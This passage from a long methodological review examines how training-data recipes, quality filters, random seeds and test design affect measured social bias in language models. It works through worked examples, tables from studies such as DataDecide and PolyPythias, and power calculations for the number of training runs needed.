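Take an invented corpus of 60 billion tokens of web pages, 20 billion of forum posts and 20 billion of reference works. A model trained only on the web pages would have a stereotype score of 70%, one trained only on the forums 65%, and one trained only on the reference works 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a mixture's score is the average of these three numbers, weighted by tokens. The full corpus then gives 0.6 × 70 + 0.2 × 65 + 0.2 × 50 = 65%. Here is what happens when the developer removes the forums:

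| What fills the gap | Web pages | Reference works | Score | Apparent effect of removing forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both other sources, in proportion | 75 billion | 25 billion | 65% | None |
| Web pages | 80 billion | 20 billion | 66% | +1 point |
| Reference works | 60 billion | 40 billion | 62% | −3 points |

The same removal appears harmless, harmful or helpful. Under this assumption, the change in the score is

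*p* × (*r* − *s*)

where *p* is the removed source's share of the corpus, *s* is the score that source would produce alone, and *r* is the score its replacement would produce alone. The forums have a score well above 50%, yet removing them makes no difference in the first row, because the text that replaces them also averages 65%.

Shortening the run to 80 billion tokens would make a replacement unnecessary, but the model would get less training. The remaining mixture would also be the same as in the first row, with three quarters web pages.

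The "effect of Reddit" in the DataDecide models is therefore the effect of replacing Reddit posts with more text from Dolma's other sources. The same applies to the recipe without code, which scored slightly higher than full Dolma on both benchmarks. If that rise is real, it need not mean that code teaches a model to avoid stereotypes, because code contains little about people, and replacing it with web pages gives the model more text from which to learn stereotypes.

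### Blending two corpora

Three recipes blend Dolma 1.7 with DCLM-Baseline. Together with the two unmixed corpora, they form a scale:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

Yahia and colleagues note that the StereoSet score does not follow the share of DCLM-Baseline. The model trained on 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher than the models trained on either corpus alone, which could not happen if a mixture's score were the weighted average of those two models' scores. That average would be 61.68%, almost 2 points below the actual score. Either the two corpora interact or this run scored high by chance.

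The CrowS-Pairs scores are more regular, rising at every step. This is reasonable evidence that replacing Dolma with DCLM-Baseline raises the score, by about 3 points when all of Dolma is replaced. But the two corpora differ in sources, cleaning and filtering, and these results don't show which of those differences causes the rise.

### Quality filters

A quality filter is a classifier that rates documents by how closely they resemble examples its developers consider good. Developers then keep only the highest-rated documents. DataDecide applies several such filters to DCLM-Baseline and to Falcon+CC, which combines Falcon with Dolma's web pages.

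| Corpus | Documents kept | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC | All | 56.05% | 61.68% |
| Falcon+CC | Top 20%, DCLM classifier | 58.44% | 62.73% |
| Falcon+CC | Top 10%, DCLM classifier | 59.75% | 63.68% |
| Falcon+CC | Top 10%, classifier retrained on Tulu 3 | 55.46% | 61.35% |
| DCLM-Baseline | All | 59.15% | 61.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 20%, DCLM classifier | 59.45% | 62.77% |
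| DCLM-Baseline | Top 10%, DCLM classifier | 57.30% | 62.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 10%, FineWeb-Edu classifier | 55.40% | 60.30% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 3%, FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.00% | 59.97% |

Keeping the top 10% of documents as ranked by the DCLM classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 points on DCLM-Baseline. The results may differ because the classifier removed different kinds of text from each dataset. DCLM-Baseline had already been through a quality filter, so the classifier was choosing among documents that had passed a similar test. On Falcon+CC, it was separating such documents from ordinary web pages.

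Measured bias also depends on which text the classifier is trained to treat as good. With Falcon+CC, filtering with a classifier retrained on Tulu 3, a collection of fine-tuning data, led to a CrowS-Pairs score 4.3 points lower than filtering with the standard DCLM classifier, though both kept a tenth of the documents.

These classifiers were not designed to detect social bias, and a well-written document can still be offensive. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on corpora with different filters and sources. Removing low-quality text improved performance on most tasks but made the models produce more toxic language (insults, threats, profanity and sexually explicit text). This was partly because books were rated as high quality but had the most toxic content of any source in the corpus.

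The study's evidence on social groups is weaker. Longpre and colleagues also gave the models prompts about gender, race and religion and measured how often the continuations were toxic. Leaving out books lowered this measure from 4.6 to 4.0, but each figure had an uncertainty of 0.7 or 0.8. A model can also repeat a stereotype politely, which a toxicity score would not measure.

### Adding text without removing any

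Researchers can avoid the replacement problem by adding new text without removing any of the original. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) held the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25%, the training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer.

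The added 4chan posts made the base model's output more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to suppress. When Li and colleagues adjusted the models' internal values to steer them away from toxic language, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan data became less toxic than models trained with none. The researchers suggest that the posts had given the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity. They did not test stereotypes, but their result is a reason not to judge a training mix by the base model alone.

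Adding a very small amount of text changes the mix of sources while barely changing the length of training. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) used GPT-4o to write 1,000 short stereotyped sentences and added none, a third or all of them to about 1.5 million sentences from Wikipedia. Even the full set made up only 0.07% of the sentences, and a smaller share of the words. They used each mix to train n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences, and small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

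The n-gram models' CrowS-Pairs scores rose by 1 point at most. The small transformers responded more strongly, but a set of larger ones did not:

| Stereotyped sentences added | Small transformers | Larger transformers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| A third | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| All | 52.4% | 49.1% |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that greater capacity makes a model more robust to bias in its data. The evidence for this is thin, because the larger transformers had only 12 to 14 million weights, about a hundredth the size of the DataDecide models above, and their scores varied by about 3 points between configurations.

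The rise in the small transformers could also have another explanation. CrowS-Pairs consists of short statements about people, which are rare in an encyclopedia, so the added sentences may have taught the models about such statements in general, as well as about the stereotypes in them. Adding 1,000 sentences of the same length about the same groups, but with the stereotypes reversed, would separate the two effects.

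### Wikipedia in three different years

Kabir and colleagues also compared Wikipedia text from August 2018, October 2020 and April 2024. With no stereotyped sentences added, small transformers with standard attention scored an average of 34% for 2018, 47% for 2020 and 45% for 2024. The n-gram models varied less, at 41%, 44% and 42%. Kabir and colleagues attribute the differences to changes in Wikipedia's content.

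However, the three samples differ in sentence length as well as date. Each has the same number of sentences, but the average sentence has 22 words in the 2018 sample, 29 in the 2020 sample and 15 in the 2024 sample, so the 2020 models trained on nearly twice as many words as the 2024 models. Wikipedia's sentences are unlikely to have become half as long in four years, so the samples probably differ in which articles they include or how the text was extracted.

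As a check, Kabir and colleagues trained models on three separate samples of 100,000 sentences from 2020 and found that the scores differed by at most 2.3 points. But they had mixed stereotyped sentences into all three samples. In the main experiment, adding the full set of these sentences almost eliminated the differences between years for the same type of transformer, with averages of 48%, 47% and 48%. The scores in the check might therefore have been similar even if the samples themselves had quite different effects.

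### Exchanging one source for another

When a study compares two sources directly, the text that replaces a source is part of what it tests. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), is an early example. They continued pretraining two finished models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of about equal size, which covered left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and Reddit. They first used a classifier to remove hateful content, to test whether ordinary partisan text was enough to make a difference.

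They measured political leaning with 62 statements from the political compass test, which has a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest change they highlight was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other changes were small.

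Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the RoBERTa versions on the same examples to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 for detecting hate speech against Black people and 85.1 for hate speech against white people. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0 and 86.9, respectively. The choice of source still affected how well the fine-tuned classifier detected hate speech against each group.

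The equal sizes rule out the amount of text as an explanation, but left-leaning and right-leaning forums differ in topics, vocabulary and users as well as politics. The experiment, like the pronoun swaps in Pythia and OLMo 2, began with models that had already learned their biases, so it does not show how those biases arose.

### Which property of the text is responsible?

The largest change in the DataDecide results came from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which identifies educational web pages. Keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that the classifier ranked highest lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15% to 52.00%. A developer who plans to use this filter on this corpus, with a similar model and token budget, can use that drop as an estimate of the filter's effect without knowing why it works.

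Someone who wants to apply this result to another corpus needs to know why the educational pages gave a low score. The pages may contain fewer stereotypes, or just mention social groups less often. Their style may also differ so much from the sentences in CrowS-Pairs that the model has weaker preferences between those sentences. FineWeb-Edu also consists of educational pages but gave a score of 57.19%, so educational content does not guarantee a low score.

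To test whether one property of the training text affects bias, a researcher has to compare removing text that has the property with removing the same amount of text that does not. Trhlik and colleagues did this for toxicity in their small BERT-like model. Deleting the toxic or hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, clearly reduced the combined bias score and slightly reduced language performance. Deleting an equal number of non-toxic sentences reduced performance just as much but lowered bias less, if at all. This suggests that the loss of text explains the drop in performance but not all of the drop in bias.

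In a third version, Trhlik and colleagues had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences in inoffensive words while preserving their meaning. Bias fell only a little. They suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced its own biases. Another possibility is that the rewritten sentences still linked the same groups with the same traits, and that the offensive wording was never the main problem.

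## How many training runs separate an effect from chance?

The best available estimate is that reliably detecting a 1-point difference in CrowS-Pairs scores between two data recipes takes about 23 training runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 6 of each. This estimate depends on how much the score varies between runs that differ only by chance, and the best measurements of that variation come from fairly small models. Yahia and colleagues compared their 25 recipes using one run of each.

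### Why the same recipe gives different models

In the Pythia models, a new seed changes the starting weights, the order of the data, and which documents appear in the same training sequence. The grouping of documents changes because the training program shuffles whole documents before joining them into sequences of fixed length.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effects of starting weights and data order separately by training a 300-million-weight model five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105 (√(0.0076² + 0.0072²)). Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

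There is good reason to expect a second source of randomness to add little, because training magnifies tiny differences and one source can therefore produce most of the variation between runs. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent made models vary roughly as much as any other source of randomness did, both in image classification and in a small language model.

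Hardware also matters because of this instability. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. When many processors share the work, the order can differ from one run to the next.

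When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of OLMo 2's training on unaltered text, accuracy on their selected exam questions had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 4.9 points across three reruns of only 150 to 500 steps. The reruns shared a starting checkpoint and data order, so they measure only hardware noise. Comparison with these reruns can show that an edit to the text had an effect in that run of OLMo 2, but not that it would have the same effect with other seeds.

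In older image classifiers, hardware noise accounted for most of the variation in accuracy. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found a standard deviation of 0.020 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different ones. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes an experiment in which measures of fairness differed by up to 12.6% between models trained with the same seed.

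When developers train on a random sample of a corpus, the choice of documents is another source of chance. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), drawing a different sample changed average test scores by about as much as changing the training seed. In models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion weights, the standard deviation was at most 0.56 points.

### What a confidence interval over test items leaves out

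Papers often give a confidence interval for a bias score that reflects only the limited number of test items. For a score *p* on *N* sentence pairs, the standard error is approximately

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

The original Pythia 410M scores 51.6% on the 1,677 pairs of CrowS-Pairs, with a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% interval of about 49.2% to 54.0%. The interval estimates how this one model would score on a very large set of similar pairs. With a million pairs, the interval would shrink to a tenth of a point either way, but a model trained with another seed could still score 2 points higher.

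Yahia and colleagues give intervals of this kind for all 25 recipe models, such as 53.8% to 58.5% for Dolma 1.7. None of these intervals includes the variation between runs. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

Testing more checkpoints from the same run does not separate an effect from chance either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats each training run as one replicate and its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. Averaging the last ten checkpoints smooths out fluctuations between steps, but it does not remove the influence of the starting weights and data order, which all ten share.

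### Ten seeds of one model

PolyPythias, with ten runs at each of five sizes, is the most useful set of repeated runs. Van der Wal and colleagues kept the corpus and settings of the original Pythia models, and stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost. At 160 million weights, they also released runs that vary only the starting weights or only the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study how much different kinds of text contribute to learning, and found that the data order may matter somewhat more than the starting weights.

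Yahia and colleagues tested the ten 410M models for social bias. At the end of training, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Individual types of bias varied more. The last column of this table gives the standard deviation we would expect if every model decided each pair by tossing a coin weighted to match the average score:

| CrowS-Pairs items | Pairs | Standard deviation across seeds | Highest minus lowest | Coin-toss standard deviation |
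|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,677 | 1.21 | 3.94 | 1.22 |
| Race | 508 | 2.25 | 6.69 | 2.22 |
| Gender | 320 | 1.31 | 4.38 | 2.75 |
| Nationality | 216 | 2.48 | 8.80 | 3.38 |
| Age | 91 | 3.85 | 10.99 | 5.20 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 19.44 | 5.83 |
| Disability | 65 | 3.91 | 12.31 | 5.55 |

The range of 19.44 points for physical appearance amounts to only 14 sentence pairs out of 72. The highest and lowest of ten random draws usually lie about three standard deviations apart, so deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a range of about 18 points. Real models consistently favor the same sentence in some pairs, so their scores should vary less than that. Some of the spread may therefore reflect real differences between the models, or related sentences may tend to change together.

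Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest length, the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. Most of the variation between runs came from the particular images in the test. Jordan found an exception when the test data differed in kind from the training data. This exception may apply to CrowS-Pairs, whose sentences are unlike most web text.

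Choosing a seed with a low bias score is not a way to reduce bias. Yahia and colleagues found that the seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and that the seeds' rankings kept changing during training.

Van der Wal and colleagues identified two of the ten runs, seeds 3 and 4, as outliers because their accuracy was unusually low and their training error spiked. These seeds also have the two lowest CrowS-Pairs scores, 50.1% and 48.8%. Without them, the standard deviation falls from 1.21 to 0.73. A researcher could reasonably exclude failed runs, but only by a rule that does not depend on the bias score and applies equally to both groups.

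### MultiBERTs and the Multi-Bootstrap

The statistical method for handling runs and test items together comes from *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Google project that trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. The researchers wanted to separate claims about one released model, which they call an artifact, from claims about the procedure that produced it.

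In their main example, an experiment on gender bias, they continued training each of the 25 models for 50,000 steps on text with gendered pronouns swapped at random. To measure bias, they trained a small classifier on top of each model to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender skew for each occupation and that occupation's gender balance in United States labour statistics.

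On average, the score fell from 0.423 before the extra training to 0.261 afterwards. Depending on the seed, it ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards, so someone who compared one original model with one unrelated altered model could have found a large fall, no change or a rise.

Sellam and colleagues tested this difference with a method they named the Multi-Bootstrap:

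1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats, so that some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 available in the same way.
3. Calculate the average difference between the altered and original models for these seeds and occupations.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign.

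The *p*-value was 0.001, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds or occupations. The swapped pronouns may not have caused all of it, though, because the original models were not trained for another 50,000 steps on unaltered text.

A second comparison shows why the method has to resample both seeds and test items. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the beginning. These models averaged a score of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that saw it only at the end. Resampling only the seeds gave a *p*-value of 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. A researcher who resampled only the seeds, ignoring the small number of occupations, would have concluded that training on swapped text from the start works better, although the evidence was inconclusive.

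### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a researcher trains *n* models on each of two recipes and compares the average scores. Each group of runs is called an arm. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/*n*). To have a good chance of detecting a true difference δ, the researcher needs δ to be about 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for *n* gives

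*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the recipes do not differ. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it really is δ. With σ = 1.21 and δ = 1, *n* = 2 × 7.84 × 1.46 ≈ 23. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

| Measure | σ (points) | Runs per arm to detect 1 point | Runs per arm to detect 2 points |
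|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, all items | 0.84 | 12 | 3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, all items | 1.21 | 23 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.31 | 27 | 7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 5.91 | 548 | 137 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, because it treats σ as known. A researcher estimating σ from the same runs would use a *t*-test, which requires about one more run per arm, so 23 becomes 24 and 6 becomes 7.

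A larger problem is that the estimate of σ, 1.21, comes from only ten runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true σ is about 0.83 to 2.20, and detecting a 1-point difference could take from 11 to 76 runs per arm. The two failed runs cast doubt on the assumption of normality, and leaving them out would lower the requirement to about 9 runs per arm.

Few developers could afford even the smallest of these numbers of training runs for a large model. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that pretraining comparisons at this scale rarely repeat runs with independent seeds, and cites two studies that ran each method once, on models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

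### Pairing runs by seed

A researcher can reduce the number of runs by using the same seeds in both arms and comparing the runs pair by pair. If a seed tends to raise or lower the score in both arms, that effect largely cancels in the difference. When σ is the same in both arms and the paired scores have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed is *n*(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 23 runs per arm to 12, while a correlation of zero would leave the number at 23.

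In practice, pairing can reduce the number of runs needed by a modest amount. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) lists the errors of 520-million-weight models that repeated a limited set of training text either 8 or 16 times. Based on those errors, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by about 44% in the first six pairs of runs and 20% in the next six, which would reduce the number of runs needed by the same proportions.

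The direction of a small effect can remain uncertain even with paired seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect of a preliminary training stage on scores in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three paired seeds.

If a tiny change to one weight is enough to make two runs diverge, sharing only the starting weights may not keep their scores closely correlated. Two arms that branch from a late checkpoint share much more of their training. Partial retraining therefore has a statistical advantage and also takes less compute, provided the researcher repeats it from several independently trained models, as Sellam and colleagues did. Runs are harder to pair when the researcher is comparing whole data recipes, because two different corpora cannot supply the same documents in the same order.

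### Applying the estimate to the data recipes

The model trained on 75% DCLM-Baseline scored 63.49% on StereoSet, compared with 61.92% for the model trained on DCLM-Baseline alone. If these models also had a spread of 0.84 points, the standard error of a difference between two single runs would be 0.84 × √2, or 1.19 points. The gap of 1.57 points would then be about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

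By the same reasoning, the 7-point drop in the CrowS-Pairs score after the strictest educational filter is about 4.2 standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance. The evidence that the DCLM classifier affects the score is weaker. With that classifier, the score rose 3.70 points on one corpus, about 2.2 standard errors, and fell 1.85 points on the other, about 1.1 standard errors.

The standard deviation across all 25 recipes was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet. If the borrowed standard deviations between seeds (1.21 and 0.84 points) apply to these recipes, differences between seeds would account for about half of the variance on each benchmark (1.21²/1.77² = 47% and 0.84²/1.14² = 54%).

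These calculations use the spread from another model family, which has less than half as many weights as the recipe models and was trained on a different corpus. The spread in the recipe models could easily be larger or smaller. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some recipes, accuracy on most of their tests of general ability had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between 1B runs.

Replacing the borrowed figure requires no new training. Yahia and colleagues left out 50 finished 1B models, two for every recipe. Testing these would show how much bias scores vary between seeds and give each recipe a score averaged over three runs.

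### What a single run can support

The broad course of training varies much less between runs than the final scores do. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size went through similar phases of learning at similar steps, apart from the two failed runs. In Yahia and colleagues' tests, the bias scores of the ten 410M models all rose quickly early in pretraining and then stayed fairly level. The early rise in the single run of OLMo 2 1B is therefore unlikely to be due to its particular seed.

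Training runs with similar curves can still give different answers to the same questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers across seeds on two sets of science questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ settled at about 0.5, even though the models' overall accuracy was similar. A claim that a training recipe produces one particular stereotype in a model therefore needs more runs than a claim about the model's average score.

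A single run is enough for a claim about a released model, such as how biased it is or whether its score changed between two checkpoints. The main source of uncertainty is then the limited number of test items. One run per recipe can also reveal a difference between recipes that is several times the usual variation between seeds, if someone has measured that variation in similar models.

Single runs at several model sizes can together provide evidence of an effect. In the Pythia experiment, swapping pronouns lowered the WinoBias score at all four sizes. If the swap had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall one time in 16. The CrowS-Pairs gender scores also fell at every size, but they came from the same four models, so they do not count as four more runs.

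## Is the same bias being measured at every stage?

Bias scores from different stages only partly measure the same thing. A score depends on the test and the prompt as well as the model, and researchers often have to change both the test and the prompt between an early checkpoint and a finished assistant. Even if the test stays the same, a score of 50% means something different for a model that has barely learned English than for a capable one. Repeating the training runs doesn't solve this problem, because the problem affects every run.

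### Question tests on early checkpoints

Yahia and colleagues tried to use BBQ, the multiple-choice test, throughout the training of OLMo 2. Early checkpoints often gave no valid answer, either as a letter or as the text of an option, even with five worked examples in the prompt, so the team used sentence pairs to track bias over time. Tests of finished assistants usually score written answers instead, because that is the form in which people use an assistant. An account of bias across all of training can therefore combine two different measures.

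A valid answer may still be weak evidence about bias, because a model may favor particular answer letters. OLMo 2 1B and 7B did so even after fine-tuning. The 13B model did too at first, but its answers became more evenly spread across the letters later in pretraining. Comparing the three sizes on BBQ therefore partly measures how well they handle multiple-choice questions.

Graphs can make a checkpoint without a valid bias score look unbiased. When more than 1% of a checkpoint's answers were invalid, Yahia and colleagues plotted its bias as zero and marked it with a cross. A reader who overlooked the crosses might think that bias appeared when the model learned to answer.

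Fine-tuning can distort the comparison in another way, because BBQ's bias score for questions without enough information shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose that 80% of a model's unfounded guesses follow the stereotype, both before and after fine-tuning, while its accuracy rises from 30% to 90%. Its bias score falls from 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, where 0.6 is the 80% of guesses that follow the stereotype minus the 20% that don't. Users are better off because they see far fewer unfounded guesses, but the remaining guesses are as biased as before.

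### What a score of 50% can mean

On sentence pairs, a score near 50% can come from a fair model or from one that doesn't understand the sentences. To distinguish the two, each StereoSet item includes a third sentence with an unrelated word, such as "The chess player was fox". A model that understands the item should assign a higher probability to each of the other two sentences than to this one. A model that guesses will do so in about half of these comparisons.

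Suppose a model picks the stereotyped sentence in 70% of the items it understands and guesses on the rest. The first three rows follow this model through training, and the last shows a fair model for comparison:

| | Items understood | Sensible word preferred to unrelated word | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 10% | 55% | 52% |
| Middle checkpoint | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Finished model | 90% | 95% | 68% |
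| Fair model | 90% | 95% | 50% |

The stereotype score rises by 16 points, although the model's tendency on the items it understands never changes. The early checkpoint and the fair model have almost the same stereotype score, and only the ability score in the middle column distinguishes them. The finished model does prefer stereotyped sentences more often than the early checkpoint did, but this doesn't show that later text taught it a stronger bias.

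A real checkpoint can score close to 50% on CrowS-Pairs because its results for different types of bias happen to balance out. For example, OLMo 2 1B scored 50.5% at step 3,000 of its early run, when its perplexity on LAMBADA was still about 80, compared with 5 at the end of pretraining. It was not simply guessing, because it scored 66% on disability and 30% on religion.

### Separating the weights from the prompt

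A base model usually receives a text to continue, while an assistant receives a request in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. If their bias scores differ, the cause could be the weights, the prompt or both.

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had models predict how 1,000 people with given characteristics, such as Black Republicans, would answer questions from a large American opinion survey. Given two characteristics, the models tended to answer as if they had received only one. They neglected race and religion most, relative to how much these influence real opinions.

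Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a model's errors, the differences between its predicted answers and the real ones, to find out which characteristic it had kept. If the errors for Black Republicans resembled those for Republicans more than those for Black people, the model had kept party and dropped race. They then compared how often a model kept race with how often race was the stronger influence on real answers. If race was stronger in 50% of comparisons and the model kept it in 40%, the difference would be −10 points.

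They tested Llama 3.1 8B under three conditions:

1. The base weights with a plain prompt. This was laid out as a database of survey records, with two completed records on neutral topics (weather forecasts and commuting) and an unfinished one for the model to complete.
2. The fine-tuned weights with the same plain prompt.
3. The fine-tuned weights with the chat format.

Only the weights change between the first two conditions, and only the prompt changes between the last two. Adding the reported changes to the starting values gives these results, in percentage points:

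| Characteristic | Base weights, plain prompt | Fine-tuned weights, plain prompt | Fine-tuned weights, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −10.8 | −10.2 | −10.2 |
| Religion | −5.3 | −5.9 | −6.3 |

Most of the neglect of race and religion was therefore present before fine-tuning. The 95% interval for the effect of fine-tuning on race runs from −3.5 to +4.7 points, so a modest change in either direction is still possible. A smaller experiment with Mistral 7B compared only the first two conditions. The model's deficits of 7.3 points for race and 3.6 points for religion also changed little.

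With the plain prompt, nearly all of Llama's answers were valid, but only 78.3% of the fine-tuned Mistral model's were. Invalid answers were about equally common across characteristics, so they are unlikely to explain the result. If they had been concentrated in questions about race, the comparison would have been misleading.

The study had no fourth condition combining the base weights with the chat format, so it can't show whether the format would affect a base model differently. It also treats fine-tuning as a single step. It measures which characteristics a model ignores, and a stereotype score might respond differently to the same changes, although the same design would work for stereotypes without modification.

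### How good are CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet?

Van der Wal's doctoral dissertation, *Taking a Step Back* (2026), treats bias the way psychologists treat intelligence, as something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from imperfect tests. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it measures what its designers intended.

As one check of reliability, van der Wal proposes comparing neighbouring checkpoints late in training, when a model should be changing little. Pythia 1B does not do very well on this check. Its CrowS-Pairs score was 54.1% at both step 130,000 and step 137,000, then rose to 55.9% by the end of training at step 143,000, a net change of 30 sentence pairs out of 1,677.

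The same weights always give the same score. The noise probably comes from pairs whose two sentences are almost equally probable, where a small change in the weights can change which one the model rates as more probable. The score is steady when the weights hardly change. Across 13 checkpoints from the last fine-tuning stage of OLMo 2 1B, it stayed between 59.3% and 59.9%.

Two studies could also test the same model on the same sentence pairs and get different scores because they use different scoring rules. Yahia and colleagues divide each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes (a byte is one letter or space in ordinary English text). Suppose the stereotyped sentence has a log-probability of −24.0 and is 48 bytes long, and the other has a log-probability of −23.0 and is 44 bytes long. The other sentence is more probable as a whole, but the stereotyped one is more probable per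 byte, at −0.500 compared with −0.523.

Validity is a harder problem. Critics cited by van der Wal found annotation errors in CrowS-Pairs and pairs whose stereotype is unclear. Névéol and colleagues corrected some of the English pairs in 2022, when they extended the test to French, and Yahia and colleagues use this revised version. The corrections improve individual items but cannot show whether the items together measure one thing. StereoSet also has flaws. Yahia and colleagues give an example that compares "The chess player was asian" with "The chess player was Hispanic". Only "Hispanic" is capitalized, so a model's preference may partly reflect spelling.

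Two tests of the same bias should also broadly agree. The ten Pythia 410M models averaged 38.0% on the religion items of CrowS-Pairs and 64.2% on those of StereoSet. A score of 50% counts as unbiased, so the models count as biased against the stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs and towards them on StereoSet. Part of this gap comes from the wording of the items, since an untrained Pythia 1B scored only 27% on the same CrowS-Pairs items.

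Turning sentence pairs into questions for an assistant creates further versions of the test. Van der Wal lists published prompts for CrowS-Pairs such as "Which sentence better reflects reality?" and "Sentence A is illustrating a stereotype. Yes or no?" The first tests whether the model endorses a stereotype, and the second tests whether it can recognise one, which an unbiased model should be able to do.

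Because of such problems, a jagged bias curve may reflect the test more than the model. Van der Wal and colleagues suspected this of the variation between their Pythia runs. The dissertation also allows for the possibility that different seeds actually lead models to learn a bias to different degrees. Repeating the same flawed test can't show which explanation is right.

### Reasons to trust the broad pattern

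Comparing several measures can help to decide. If differences between models are real, two tests should tend to rank the models in the same order. The published scores of Yahia and colleagues make this easy to check:

| Models compared | What differs between them | Correlation between CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 DataDecide models | Data recipe | 0.65 |
| 10 Pythia 410M models | Seed | 0.47 |
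| 8 Pythia 410M models, without the two failed runs | Seed | −0.57 |

The tests agree moderately well about which data recipes lead to more bias. Across seeds, they agree only because of the two failed runs, and with so few models neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. These results are consistent with differences between seeds being mostly noise and differences between recipes being partly real, but they are not conclusive, because both tests compare sentence probabilities and could share distortions.

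Comparing measures of different kinds is a stronger check. In the LSTM study, which van der Wal extends in the dissertation, the correlation across occupations between the word measure and the sentence measure rose from 0.09 early in the first pass through the text to 0.53 at the end of that pass, and was 0.48 at the end of training. Removing gender information from the word representations also reduced the bias in sentences, so the two are causally connected. But they are not interchangeable, because the first round of removal reduced mainly the female bias of the words and mainly the male bias of the sentences. Van der Wal could not explain this difference.

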